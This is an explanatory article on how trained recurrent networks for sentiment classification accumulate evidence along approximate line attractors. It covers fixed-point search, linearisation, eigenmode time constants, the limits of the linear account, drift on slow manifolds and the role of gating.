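# How recurrent sentiment classifiers add up evidence: the line attractor account and its limits

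## Sentiment classification, recurrent networks and attractors

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding from the words of a text whether its author's opinion is favourable or unfavourable. In the binary version, a program learns to label texts as positive or negative from many correctly labelled examples. Customer reviews are good training examples because the reviewer's star rating can serve as the label.

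A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a review one word at a time, carrying a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. It classifies the review using only the final hidden state, so that vector must contain everything the words contributed to the classification. But plots of the individual numbers over time look like noise. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analyzed the whole vector instead and found that trained networks keep a running total of sentiment as a position along a nearly one-dimensional set of stable states, an approximate line attractor.

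They trained their networks on three collections of English text. The Yelp dataset has 500,000 user reviews, and the IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews, all strongly positive or negative. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is much smaller, with 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so the first word can affect the classification only if its trace in the hidden state survives about 175 updates.

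### From words to a score

Write x_t for the vector that represents the word at position t, and h_t for the hidden state after the network has read it. Every recurrent network then has the form

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where F is a fixed function once training is over. The same F applies to the first word and the last. After the final word the network computes a single score, the logit, as w·h + b: it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The weight vector w is the readout. A logit above zero means "positive" and a logit below zero means "negative". Only movement along the direction of w can change the score, so two hidden states may differ wildly in every other direction and still get the same label.

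Recurrent networks differ in the form of F. A "vanilla" RNN combines the old state and the new word using two weight matrices and squashes the result, recomputing the whole state at every step. Gated networks also compute gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old value to keep and how much to overwrite. The update-gate RNN has one set of gates, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three, along with a separate memory vector. A gated network can therefore hold a value for many steps by leaving a gate at "keep", whereas a vanilla RNN can do so only through the weight matrix applied to the old state.

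The natural baseline for all of these networks is a much simpler bag-of-words model. It gives every word in the vocabulary one weight, positive for "great" and negative for "awful", and sums the weights of the words in the review. Word order doesn't affect the score, which is an obvious defect. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) illustrates it with the phrase "not bad". A reader needs the first word to interpret the second, and a sum of separate weights cannot express that. Even so, the bag-of-words model performs close to the recurrent networks on all three datasets.

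A bag-of-words model that processes one word at a time is a tiny recurrent network with the update rule s_t = s_{t-1} + (weight of word t). Its hidden state is a single number. Neutral words have weights near zero and barely change it, while each emotive word raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. A recurrent network with hundreds of units could in principle do something far more elaborate. To find out whether it does, we need a way to describe how its hidden state moves and where it comes to rest.

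### Fixed points, and what makes a line of them

A fixed point of a network is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged when no word comes in: h* = F(h*, 0). Its most important property is how the network responds to a small displacement from it. At a stable fixed point, also called a point attractor, the state returns to the fixed point, while at an unstable one the displacement grows. Many fixed points in high-dimensional systems are saddles, where displacements shrink in most directions but grow in one or a few.

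A fixed point is marginally stable if a push in some direction neither shrinks nor grows, so the state stays where the push left it. A ball in a long, level trough behaves this way. It rolls back down if pushed sideways up the wall, but comes to rest in a new place if pushed lengthwise. A line attractor is a one-dimensional set of fixed points in the space of hidden states. Like the trough, it draws in nearby states but lets them rest anywhere along its length. The state's position along the line can therefore store a number, and successive pushes along the line add up because each one persists.

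Two other arrangements could also produce a yes-or-no verdict from a stream of words, without keeping a lasting total of the evidence. One has two point attractors, for "positive" and "negative", with a saddle between them. Early evidence pushes the state to one side of the saddle, and the state then moves to the attractor on that side and stays there. The other is a leaky integrator, which adds up evidence as a line attractor would but loses a fixed fraction of the total at each step, so without input it returns to a single resting state.

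Suppose a review opens with three positive words, continues with a hundred neutral ones and ends with two negative words, and that the positive and negative words are all equally strong. A line attractor ends at 3 − 2 = +1 and labels the review "positive". A leaky integrator that loses 2% of its total at each word has about 0.4 left of the opening 3 when the negative words arrive, so it ends near −1.6 and labels the review "negative". The latching system settles into its positive state long before the end. The last two words may or may not push it over the saddle, but the outcome would be the same if the review had opened with thirty positive words, because the system's state no longer reflects the size of the early lead.

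These arrangements have different fixed points. A line attractor has a continuous line of marginally stable ones, a latch has two stable ones and a saddle, and a leaky integrator has a single stable one. The difference between a line attractor and a leaky integrator is a matter of degree, because no trained network balances perfectly. A leak too slow to show over 175 words makes no practical difference when classifying a Yelp review.

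### From eye movements to trained networks

The line attractor came into the study of language from the study of eye movements. To keep looking at a point off to one side, the brain has to remember the eyes' position, and a network in the brainstem and cerebellum appears to hold that memory as persistent activity. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted the experimental data as evidence that these persistent patterns form an attractive line of fixed points. The circuit integrates eye velocity commands, in the calculus sense, to produce eye position commands. A neuron's activity decays on its own, so positive feedback within the network has to offset the decay. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* reiterates that this offset requires precisely tuned connections. The activity still decays if the feedback is too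 weak, and grows uncontrollably if it is too strong.

Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, review a wide range of attractor models and describe their "singular" success in explaining how the brain holds working memories and integrates noisy cues. But a modeller who designs a network around a line attractor learns little about whether training alone would produce one. Finding out requires a method for analysing how trained networks work.

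Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed using numerical optimisation to find a trained network's fixed points, then inferring the mechanism from how the network behaves near them. In their first test on a trained network, 1,000 units had to remember three independent bits, each of which an input pulse could flip. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were point attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, so the network latched, as the task required. Saddles between the attractors governed the switches from one memory to another.

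A different task gave something closer to a line attractor. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which could take any value in a range, so the network had to store two continuous quantities. It had only two true fixed points, but around them lay a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, states that barely move. When they ran the network from these points for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted along the sheet. A normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the slow points were effectively fixed on the timescale of the task, and they called the sheet an approximate plane attractor. To address the concern about fine tuning, they also added random noise to the trained connections. This increased the drift, but the sheet stayed roughly where it was and the network still performed the task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

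Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, applied the method to the weighing of evidence. Two macaques watched moving coloured dots and had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task, specifying only the correct final answer. The network's fixed points formed two lines, one for each cue, and its state moved along the relevant line as evidence came in. Each line had a point attractor at either end, one for each answer, which limited the running total.

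Two variants of that network show that training does not always produce a line attractor. When the researchers trained the network only on strong, noise-free evidence, it did not need prolonged integration and formed a saddle with a point attractor on either side. Weak and strong evidence for the same answer then led to the same final state. In a variant with a built-in pressure to decide, slow points did lie along a curve, but the state drifted steadily along it towards a single stable point, and the researchers declined to call the curve a line attractor. A row of slow points on a plot is therefore not enough to establish a line attractor, which must also hold the state still for as long as the task lasts.

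The evidence for the claim about monkeys is weaker than the evidence for the claim about the network, because researchers can inspect every weight in a trained network but study a brain by fitting models to recordings. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found two different mechanisms that accounted for them equally well. Sentiment classifiers do not raise this difficulty, because researchers can examine F in full.

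### Finding the fixed points of a sentiment network

Maheswaranathan and colleagues begin by running the trained network on reviews and collecting the hidden states it passes through. From a random sample of these they start a search. For any candidate state h they compute

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. This is the squared distance that the state would move in one step without input, averaged over units. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow one. An optimiser then adjusts h, with the network's weights held constant, to make q as small as it can. The starting points matter because a large network may have fixed points in regions that no review ever reaches, and these would explain nothing about how it classifies.

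The researchers accepted any state with q below 10⁻⁸ as an approximate fixed point. At that threshold a typical unit changes by about 0.0001 per step. Although a review always supplies another word, zero input is a reasonable approximation because the average word vector in these networks is very close to zero. The results did not change when the researchers used that average instead.

Next comes linearisation. F is a complicated function, but near a fixed point h* a flat approximation can stand in for it:

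h_t − h* ≈ J_rec (h_{t-1} − h*) + J_inp x_t

The recurrent Jacobian J_rec is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the previous hidden state on the next one. The input Jacobian J_inp does the same for a small change in the input word. Both depend on the chosen fixed point. In this linear approximation, each word's contribution is independent of the other words, and the final state is the sum of these contributions.

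Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for trusting the linear approximation. The linear term has to outweigh the curvature that the approximation ignores, which rules out large displacements. It also has to outweigh any residual drift at the chosen point, which at a slow point rules out very small displacements. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe two practical problems in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. The search returns a collection of fixed points without indicating which to use for a given hidden state, so analysts generally take the nearest. Small errors also build up when the linear version runs for many steps, so earlier work compared it with the real network only one step at a time.

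Linearisation also has a theoretical gap. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, but only if the fixed point is hyperbolic, meaning that no direction is exactly marginal. Every point on a perfect line attractor has a marginal direction, so the theorem does not apply there. Smith and colleagues report that this has caused no major problem in practice, but linearisation near a line still has to be justified by checking its predictions against the network. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* still used the method in 2024, on networks trained on many tasks at once. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead fits polynomial equations to the low-dimensional surfaces that attract a network's states, which preserves some of the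 nonlinearity that a Jacobian discards.

### Eigenmodes and time constants

Linearisation turns the question of memory into one about a single matrix. If a word arrives k steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is J_rec multiplied by itself k times and applied to J_inp x. To see what repeated multiplication does, one splits J_rec into eigenmodes, independent directions that each shrink or grow by a fixed factor λ, the eigenvalue, at every step. (Eigenvalues may be complex numbers, in which case the state also rotates, and the size |λ| sets the rate of decay.) The effect of the word becomes a sum over modes:

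Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

Each mode a has a right eigenvector r_a, the direction in which the mode moves the state, and a left eigenvector ℓ_a, which determines how much of the incoming word enters the mode. The two can point in different directions, as they did in the network of Mante and colleagues. There, an input could push the state along the line and still have no lasting effect, because it had no component along the marginal mode's left eigenvector.

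For memory the factor λ^k is what counts. A mode with |λ| below 1 decays, and a mode with |λ| above 1 grows. (Sussillo and Barak, and Mante and colleagues, describe their networks in continuous time, where the marginal value is 0 instead of 1.) Since "0.99" conveys little by itself, Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert each eigenvalue into a time constant τ, the number of tokens over which the mode decays to about 37% of its size. A token is roughly a word. Setting λ^t equal to e^(−t/τ) and solving gives

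τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

Values that look almost alike turn out to mean very different memories.

| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant | Effect left after 10 tokens | Effect left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 9.5 tokens | 35% | practically none |
| 0.99 | about 100 tokens | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 tokens | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 100% |

With λ = 0.999, the first word of an average Yelp review still has 84% of its original effect when the network classifies the review, so the sum weights all the words almost equally. With λ = 0.99, only 17% remains, and the closing words would outweigh the opening ones about six to one. An error of less than 1% in the eigenvalue can therefore turn a usable running total into a leaky one, which is another form of the fine-tuning problem in the eye-movement circuit. The formula for τ also gives nearly the same answer, about 1,000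 tokens, for λ = 0.999 and λ = 1.001, but with λ = 1.001 the effect of an early word grows by about 19% over 175 tokens. A long time constant is therefore evidence of memory only after checking whether the eigenvalue is above or below 1.

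## How the network stores and adds evidence along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks of all four types on all three datasets and analysed those that performed best on a validation set of examples held back from training. They describe the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in most detail, and their main measurements come from it.

### What training does to the hidden state

The researchers ran this LSTM on 1,000 test reviews, pooled all its hidden states, and applied principal components analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction in which it spreads next most, and so on. The top two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. An untrained network's states spread over many more directions on the same reviews, so training, rather than the text or the LSTM's equations, confines the states to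 a few directions.

Because the hidden state varies mostly along a few directions, a two-dimensional plot shows most of its movement. The state starts near the middle. Words such as "amazing" and "great" move it a little towards one end of the plot, "bad" and "horrible" move it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. By the end of the review, it has usually moved well to the side that matches the predicted label.

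This looks like a line attractor, but a leaky integrator with a slow leak could produce a very similar plot. The researchers therefore set out four things that should hold if the network approximates a line attractor:

1. The fixed points form a roughly one-dimensional set, which runs in the direction of the readout.
2. Every fixed point attracts nearby states and is marginally stable. Without informative words, the state settles quickly and then stays put.
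3. Around each fixed point, positive and negative words push the state in directions that can be told apart by a straight boundary.
4. The network retains these pushes and adds them up along the line.

### A line of resting states

The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points with q below 10⁻⁸, and other thresholds gave similar results. The fixed points lay along a thin curve on the PCA plot. The plot's axes were fitted only to the hidden states, but they also captured a very high percentage of the variance in the fixed points. The researchers took this as a sign that the network's state stays close to the curve while it processes text.

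A flat plot can hide thickness in the directions it leaves out, so the researchers checked with locally linear embedding, which works out coordinates from each point's nearest neighbours in the full space of hidden states. It gave each fixed point a single coordinate θ between −1 and 1, which agreed well with the point's position along the plotted curve.

The main direction of the curve, m, was aligned with the readout w. This alignment lets the running total affect the label, which it could not do if the line ran at right angles to w. The network labels states at one end of the line strongly positive and states at the other end strongly negative, with the boundary somewhere between.

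To test whether the fixed points attract nearby states, the researchers started the LSTM from randomly chosen states it had visited on test reviews and ran it with no input words. They measured its velocity, the size of each step relative to the size of the state. In every run, the velocity approached zero within a few steps, and it was often small from the start. So the state is usually near a fixed point already, and when it isn't, it quickly moves close to one.

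A leaky integrator would also pass this test. With a time constant of 100 tokens, it would cover only 1% of the remaining distance to its resting state at each step, so it would appear almost stationary. The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian are better evidence. At fixed points all along the line, nearly every eigenmode was stable and most decayed quickly. The slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, though this varied from hundreds to thousands along the line. The next two had time constants of about 100 tokens. Since the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a handful of modes can carry information from the first sentence to the last.

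The slow mode and the line of fixed points are closely related mathematically. Suppose the line were exact, and let h*(θ) be the fixed point at position θ. Then F(h*(θ), 0) = h*(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

J_rec (dh*/dθ) = dh*/dθ

The vector dh*/dθ points along the line, so the direction of the line is a right eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue exactly 1. A true line of fixed points therefore has a mode that neither grows nor decays, and finding this mode is more of a consistency check than a second discovery. The eigenvalues are still useful because they show how close the eigenvalue along an approximate line is to the ideal value of 1. They also show that the remaining modes decay. A line of fixed points does not guarantee this, since a state slightly off the line could instead move further away.

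### The lasting effect of one word

To see how such a network adds up words, suppose that it starts at a fixed point h* and write d_t for its displacement from h* after t words. In the linear approximation, each step multiplies the old displacement by J_rec and adds the push from the new word:

d_1 = J_inp x_1

d_2 = J_rec J_inp x_1 + J_inp x_2

d_3 = J_rec² J_inp x_1 + J_rec J_inp x_2 + J_inp x_3

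The pattern continues, so a word with k words after it contributes J_rec^k J_inp x.

To split that power into eigenmodes, let the columns of R be the right eigenvectors r_a, let the rows of L be the left eigenvectors ℓ_a, and let Λ hold the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Then J_rec = RΛL, where L is the inverse of R. Squaring gives RΛLRΛL. The product LR in the middle cancels, which leaves RΛ²L, and each further multiplication raises the power of Λ by one. So J_rec^k = RΛ^kL, which gives the sum over modes

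Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

Most of the terms vanish within a few words, while for the slowest mode λ_1^k stays fairly close to 1 over the length of a review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues restrict their analysis to this mode, while allowing that other slow modes probably contribute. What remains is

lasting effect of x ≈ r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x)

The number k has dropped out. A word's lasting effect no longer depends on where in the review it stood, which is exactly what a running total requires. Adding the effects of all the words and applying the readout gives

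logit ≈ c + (w · r_1) Σ_t (ℓ_1 · J_inp x_t)

where c is the logit at the starting point. This is a bag-of-words model in which the weight of a word x is (w · r_1)(ℓ_1 · J_inp x).

The derivation uses the same two Jacobians for every word, although both change as the state moves along the line. The sum is accurate only if a word's weight is similar at every fixed point the state passes. Even with the Jacobians from the nearest fixed point, the linear version predicts the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%.

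### What the eigenvectors do

In the expression r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x), the left eigenvector ℓ_1 determines how much of a word's push the network retains, and the right eigenvector r_1 sets the direction in which the network stores it. The researchers call the retained amount, ℓ_1 · J_inp x, the input projection.

An invented network with two units, h₁ and h₂, shows how much the difference between the two vectors matters. Suppose that without input its update is

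new h₁ = h₁ + 0.5 h₂

new h₂ = 0.5 h₂

Any state with h₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so the network has a perfect line attractor along the h₁ axis. The right eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is (1, 0), which points along the line. The left eigenvector is (1, 1). Three pushes, each from the state (0, 0), have these effects:

| Push | After one step | After two steps | Eventually | Left eigenvector · push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
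| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The push (0, 1) is at right angles to the line, but it eventually moves the state one unit along it. The push (1, −1) moves the state one unit along the line at first, but the state then returns to where it started. In both cases the left eigenvector predicts the final position, while the push's immediate component along the line may mislead. So a plot of how each word moves the hidden state when it is read is not enough to tell which words will have a lasting effect.

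The two vectors also have these separate roles in networks trained on tasks other than sentiment classification. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues call them the "input mode" and the "output mode". In the networks trained on the monkeys' colour-and-motion task, changing the cue turns the input mode until it is at right angles to the irrelevant evidence, while the output mode keeps its direction. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* interprets networks trained to answer questions about cause and effect in the same way. In those networks, an input aligned with the left eigenvector moves the state along a line attractor towards the answer "true".

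A sentiment network receives no cue. Its left eigenvector has to separate positive words from negative ones and filter out neutral ones. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate bag-of-words classifier and used the sign and size of its weights to pick out positive, negative and neutral words. They computed J_inp x for these words at the LSTM's fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects.

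Averaged over 100 words of each kind, the input projections were near zero for neutral words and larger, with opposite signs, for positive and negative words. This held reliably across the fixed points, as the additive account requires. A simple sum couldn't describe the network if "great" counted as positive evidence at one end of the line and negative evidence at the other. But this choice of words makes a clean result more likely, because another classifier had already marked them as clearly positive or clearly negative. The test therefore doesn't show how well the network separates words with middling weights.

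The remaining prediction is that r_1 points along the line, as it must if informative words move the state from one fixed point to a neighbouring one. The researchers measured the overlap between r_1 and m at every fixed point and found them highly aligned, far more than random directions were. But that difference is easy to get, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap is only about 0.04, where 1 means perfect alignment. The equation for dh*/dθ also implies that r_1 and m would coincide if the line were exact. The alignment therefore confirms that the 500 points behave as parts of one line, but it adds little evidence beyond that.

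All of these measurements come from an intact network. Jacobians are derivatives, so they predict the effect of a small push. But the researchers never moved the state along the line halfway through a review to see whether the logit shifted by the expected amount and stayed there, and they never removed the line to test whether classification failed. Apart from the runs in which they withheld the words, their evidence that the line carries the running total is observational. It is consistent with a network that classifies entirely by position along the line, but also with one in which the line carries most of the evidence and something else in the hidden state decides the harder cases.

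### Counting with weights

The network gives some words more weight than others, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues' summary of it as "simply counting" positive and negative words is a little misleading. A short review shows the difference: "Delicious noodles, friendly staff, but a slow, overpriced bar." The input projections in this table are invented, as are the other two numbers needed for the calculation, w · r_1 = 0.8 and a starting logit of −0.1.

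| Word | Input projection (invented) | Position along the line | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | +2.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| noodles | +0.1 | 2.1 | 1.58 |
| friendly | +1.2 | 3.3 | 2.54 |
| staff | 0 | 3.3 | 2.54 |
| but | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.38 |
| a | 0 | 3.1 | 2.38 |
| slow | −0.9 | 2.2 | 1.66 |
| overpriced | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| bar | 0 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

The review has two plainly positive words and two plainly negative ones, so counting them gives a tie. The weighted sum is +1.1, so the label is "positive". If the reviewer had written "filthy" instead of "slow", and "filthy" had a value of −2.5, the count would still be tied, but the final position and the logit would both be −0.5 and the label would be "negative".

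The table also shows that words without obvious sentiment can have weights. "But" gets a small negative value here because a reviewer who writes it may well be about to complain. Training can pick up such regularities for any word in the vocabulary. Adding word weights still cannot handle "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that their networks had another mechanism for such phrases.

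In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) later used a task designed so that counting gives the right answer. They trained networks on artificial phrases made of only three words, "good" (+1), "bad" (−1) and "neutral" (0), and the sign of the total determined each phrase's label. A network trained on these phrases developed a one-dimensional line of fixed points aligned with its readouts. "Good" moved the state along the line towards the positive label, and "bad" moved it towards the negative one. The researchers judged the result a qualitative match for the networks trained on real reviews.

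So a task that requires only counting is enough to produce the line, but a network with a line can do more than count. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a GRU on another toy language, which contained an intensifier and a negator as well as words with fixed values. The network had a line attractor, with a single eigenvalue very close to 1 at each slow point, and it also handled both modifiers correctly. The line is less surprising here than in the Yelp networks, because the researchers supplied the correct running total after every word. A Yelp network gets one label for a whole review and has to arrive at the running total by itself.

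A word's effect can depend on where the state is. In networks that Aitken and colleagues trained to sort news articles into three topics, a given word moved the state by a roughly uniform amount across the whole set of fixed points. But in networks they trained to divide totals of "good" and "bad" into three or five grades instead of two, each word's effect depended strongly on the state's location. Whether a word has a constant weight therefore has to be measured in each network, because a task that can be solved by adding does not guarantee it.

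### Twelve networks and one exception

Maheswaranathan and colleagues publish the same set of plots for each of the twelve combinations of four architectures and three datasets. For nearly every combination, they report that the fixed points lie along a line, that the slowest mode's left eigenvector separates positive from negative words, and that its right eigenvector points along the line.

Vanilla RNNs have no gates to hold a value, yet those trained on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank also formed a line attractor. Nothing in their update rule favours this solution, so the demands of the task more likely explain it.

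A conference reviewer of the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that the gap between the input projections of positive and negative words varied between networks, citing the LSTM trained on IMDB as an example. The reviewer added that, of the LSTM and the vanilla RNN trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the one with the wider gap seemed to be less accurate. If so, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a network classifies. The reviewer also suggested examining variation along a single line, for instance by testing whether evidence accumulates faster where the state drifts more.

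The claim of universality also rests on a selected sample, the best-performing networks, so the results don't show how often an ordinary training run ends in a line attractor. Later studies support the general pattern, though not all are independent. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also co-wrote the study by Aitken and colleagues, which again found integration along sets of slow points in LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* describes qualitatively the same dynamics across several architectures on simple integration tasks. Other groups can check the result with RENN, a public code library for training such networks and finding their fixed points.

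Other text classifiers may have different kinds of fixed points. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applied the same kind of search, with the same 10⁻⁸ threshold, to recurrent networks that sort short requests into seven intents, and found saddles as well as stable fixed points. In a sentiment network that follows the line attractor account, all the fixed points along the line should attract.

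The exception among the twelve is the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, whose hidden states show an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe this as another solution to the task. In a linearised network, an oscillation of this kind comes from a pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude above 1. The state swings around the fixed point, and the swings grow until the squashing function limits them. Because the state never comes to rest, it contradicts the prediction that it should settle when no informative words arrive. The researchers do not work out how this network stores its evidence. It still labelled about 93% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, close to the bag-of-words model, so a recurrent network can reach that accuracy without its state settling on a line.

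## How exact the line is

For the networks that do settle on a line, the line attractor account is approximate in two ways. The states on the line are not quite fixed points, so the running total drifts even when no evidence arrives. The linear equations that reduce the network to a sum of word weights also only approximate the network's own equations.

### Replacing the network with its linear version

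Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the second error on the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. At every word of a test review they computed the next hidden state twice, once with the LSTM's full update and once with the Jacobians from the nearest fixed point. They then divided the distance between the two results by the length of the true state vector:

error = ‖h_LSTM − h_linear‖ / ‖h_LSTM‖

The error was around 10% over many test reviews. The linear version restarted from the LSTM's true state at each word, so errors could not carry over from one word to the next.

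Whether a 10% error is small depends on how far a word moves the state. If a typical word moves the state by 10% of its length, predicting no movement would also give an error of about 10%. The researchers don't compare their error with that of predicting no movement. Their figure shows that the linear version gets close to the true state, but not how well it predicts the word's effect.

Residual drift at the fixed points is too small to explain the error. At the researchers' threshold, a typical unit drifts by about 0.0001 per step, which would be 10% of the state only if a typical unit had a value of about 0.001. Curvature is a likelier cause, because an LSTM multiplies gates by other quantities that also depend on the word, and a linear equation has no such products.

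When the researchers ran the linear version by itself for many words, its errors accumulated and its path diverged from the LSTM's. A line attractor is especially prone to this because the same slow mode carries both real evidence and errors along the line, so they last equally long. Errors that push the state off the line mostly die out. Suppose a clearly positive word is worth 1 and each word adds an error of 0.02 along the line. Over 175 words, errors with random signs typically add up to about 0.26, while errors that all have the same sign add up to 3.5.

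The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original LSTM, which the researchers attribute to the accumulated errors. A linear model they trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the original, so linearity alone does not explain the linearised version's lower accuracy.

The trained model's 3% figure shows that the task needs little beyond linear updates, but not that the LSTM performs it that way. The trained model is a different network with its own weights, and training adjusted those weights to work together over whole reviews, whereas the LSTM's Jacobians never had to work by themselves.

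The failure of the linearised LSTM doesn't refute the line attractor account either. An LSTM could keep an accurate total on a slightly curved line, with word weights that vary a little along it, and a linear copy would still get the total wrong. But the failure does rule out the stronger claim that the eigenvectors and word weights can replace the network on a given review. They only describe the kind of computation it performs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues draw this conclusion only for a single linearised version, so one that switches between fixed points as the state moves might still work.

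Smith and colleagues built such a description, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. They train a recurrent network together with a small auxiliary network, which takes the current state and returns a point to linearise around. Training penalises movement of this point under the recurrent update, as well as differences between the linear version and the recurrent network. On a task that required the network to add up one of two noisy inputs, the linear version had a smaller error when run through whole trials than ordinary linearisation had over single steps, so a linear description of an integrator can stay accurate for a long time.

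Joint training can change the network it is meant to explain. In a three-bit memory task, it altered the arrangement of fixed points even when it started from the weights of an already trained GRU. The researchers saw no dramatic change in the network that added up inputs, and they did not test a sentiment classifier.

### Why an exact line does not last

Drift, the other error, is practically unavoidable. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the reason with a network of two units that suppress each other. Call their activities x₁ and x₂, and let w be the strength of the suppression. While both units are active, they follow these equations in continuous time:

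rate of change of x₁ = 1 − x₁ − w x₂

rate of change of x₂ = 1 − x₂ − w x₁

With w = 1, both rates are zero whenever x₁ + x₂ = 1, so every point on that segment is a resting state and the network has a perfect line attractor. For other values of w, subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference D = x₁ − x₂, which gives the position along the line, changes at the rate (w − 1)D.

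| Suppression w | What happens to D | Resting states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | shrinks by about 1% per unit of time | one, in the middle |
| 1 | stays where it is | every point on the segment |
| 1.01 | grows by about 1% per unit of time until one unit falls silent | a stable one at each end and an unstable one in the middle |

The first row describes a leaky integrator and the last a latch, the two rivals of the line attractor. In this network, an arbitrarily small change in one weight can turn the line into either of them. When Ságodi and colleagues considered small random changes to all four connections between the units, three quarters of the changes left a single stable point and one quarter left two stable points with an unstable one between them. Some changes preserve a line, but the probability of picking one at random is zero. Training adjusts a network's weights in small, noisy steps,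 so it has essentially no chance of landing on an exact line, and if it did, the next step would destroy the line.

The state still moves rapidly to a segment very close to the old one, then drifts slowly along it. Adding the two equations shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ settles quickly at 2/(1 + w), which is about 1.005 when w = 0.99. A curve or surface that attracts nearby states, and along which they drift slowly, is called a slow manifold.

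Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this happens in general. The theorem applies to a bounded, connected set of fixed points if the system is smooth enough and nearby states approach the set at a definite rate. After any sufficiently small change to the system, a set of the same shape remains close to the original and still attracts nearby states. States on this new set stay on it, though they may leave at its ends, and they move at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

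Conversely, if the fastest drift anywhere on a slow manifold is η, then a change no larger than η would turn the manifold into a true continuous attractor (a line, ring or sheet of fixed points). The speed η therefore measures how far a network is from the ideal. It also limits memory error, because a stored value drifts an average distance of at most t × η in time t.

We can roughly apply this calculation to a sentiment network. A typical unit that drifts by 0.0001 per step moves by at most 0.0175 over 175 words, which is less than 1% of the range from −1 to 1 in which an LSTM's hidden values lie. This suggests that the drift is small, but it is not conclusive, because the line may occupy only a small part of that range. The search for fixed points also keeps only states slower than its threshold, so it would miss any faster stretches between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not give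 a top speed for the whole line. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a top speed of the order of 0.001 to 0.0001 for a different task, in which trained networks had to remember the target of an eye movement.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, ten for each combination of type and size, on tasks such as tracking a heading by adding up turns over 256 steps. Since a heading is an angle, the ideal solution is a ring of fixed points instead of a line. The trained networks had rings along which the state moved slowly. Most of these rings contained a limited number of stable fixed points with saddles between them, and the number varied across networks.

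The memory error stayed within the predicted bound over the 256 steps on which the networks were trained. Networks that performed equally well over that period could differ greatly when run for longer. In most of them, the state drifted to a nearby stable point, so networks with fewer stable points eventually lost more of the angle. By analogy, two LSTMs with the same accuracy on Yelp reviews could have different true fixed points, because no ordinary review is long enough to expose the difference. The analogy is imperfect because Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states during training, which favours solutions that attract nearby states.

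### How gates make slow states

A slow manifold is useful only if the drift is slow enough, and gates make slowness easy to achieve. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, studied networks with random weights, before any training. Each unit of a GRU follows the rule

new h = z × old h + (1 − z) × c

where z is the update gate and c is a candidate value that the network computes from the old state and the current word. With z close to 1, the gate is set to "keep".

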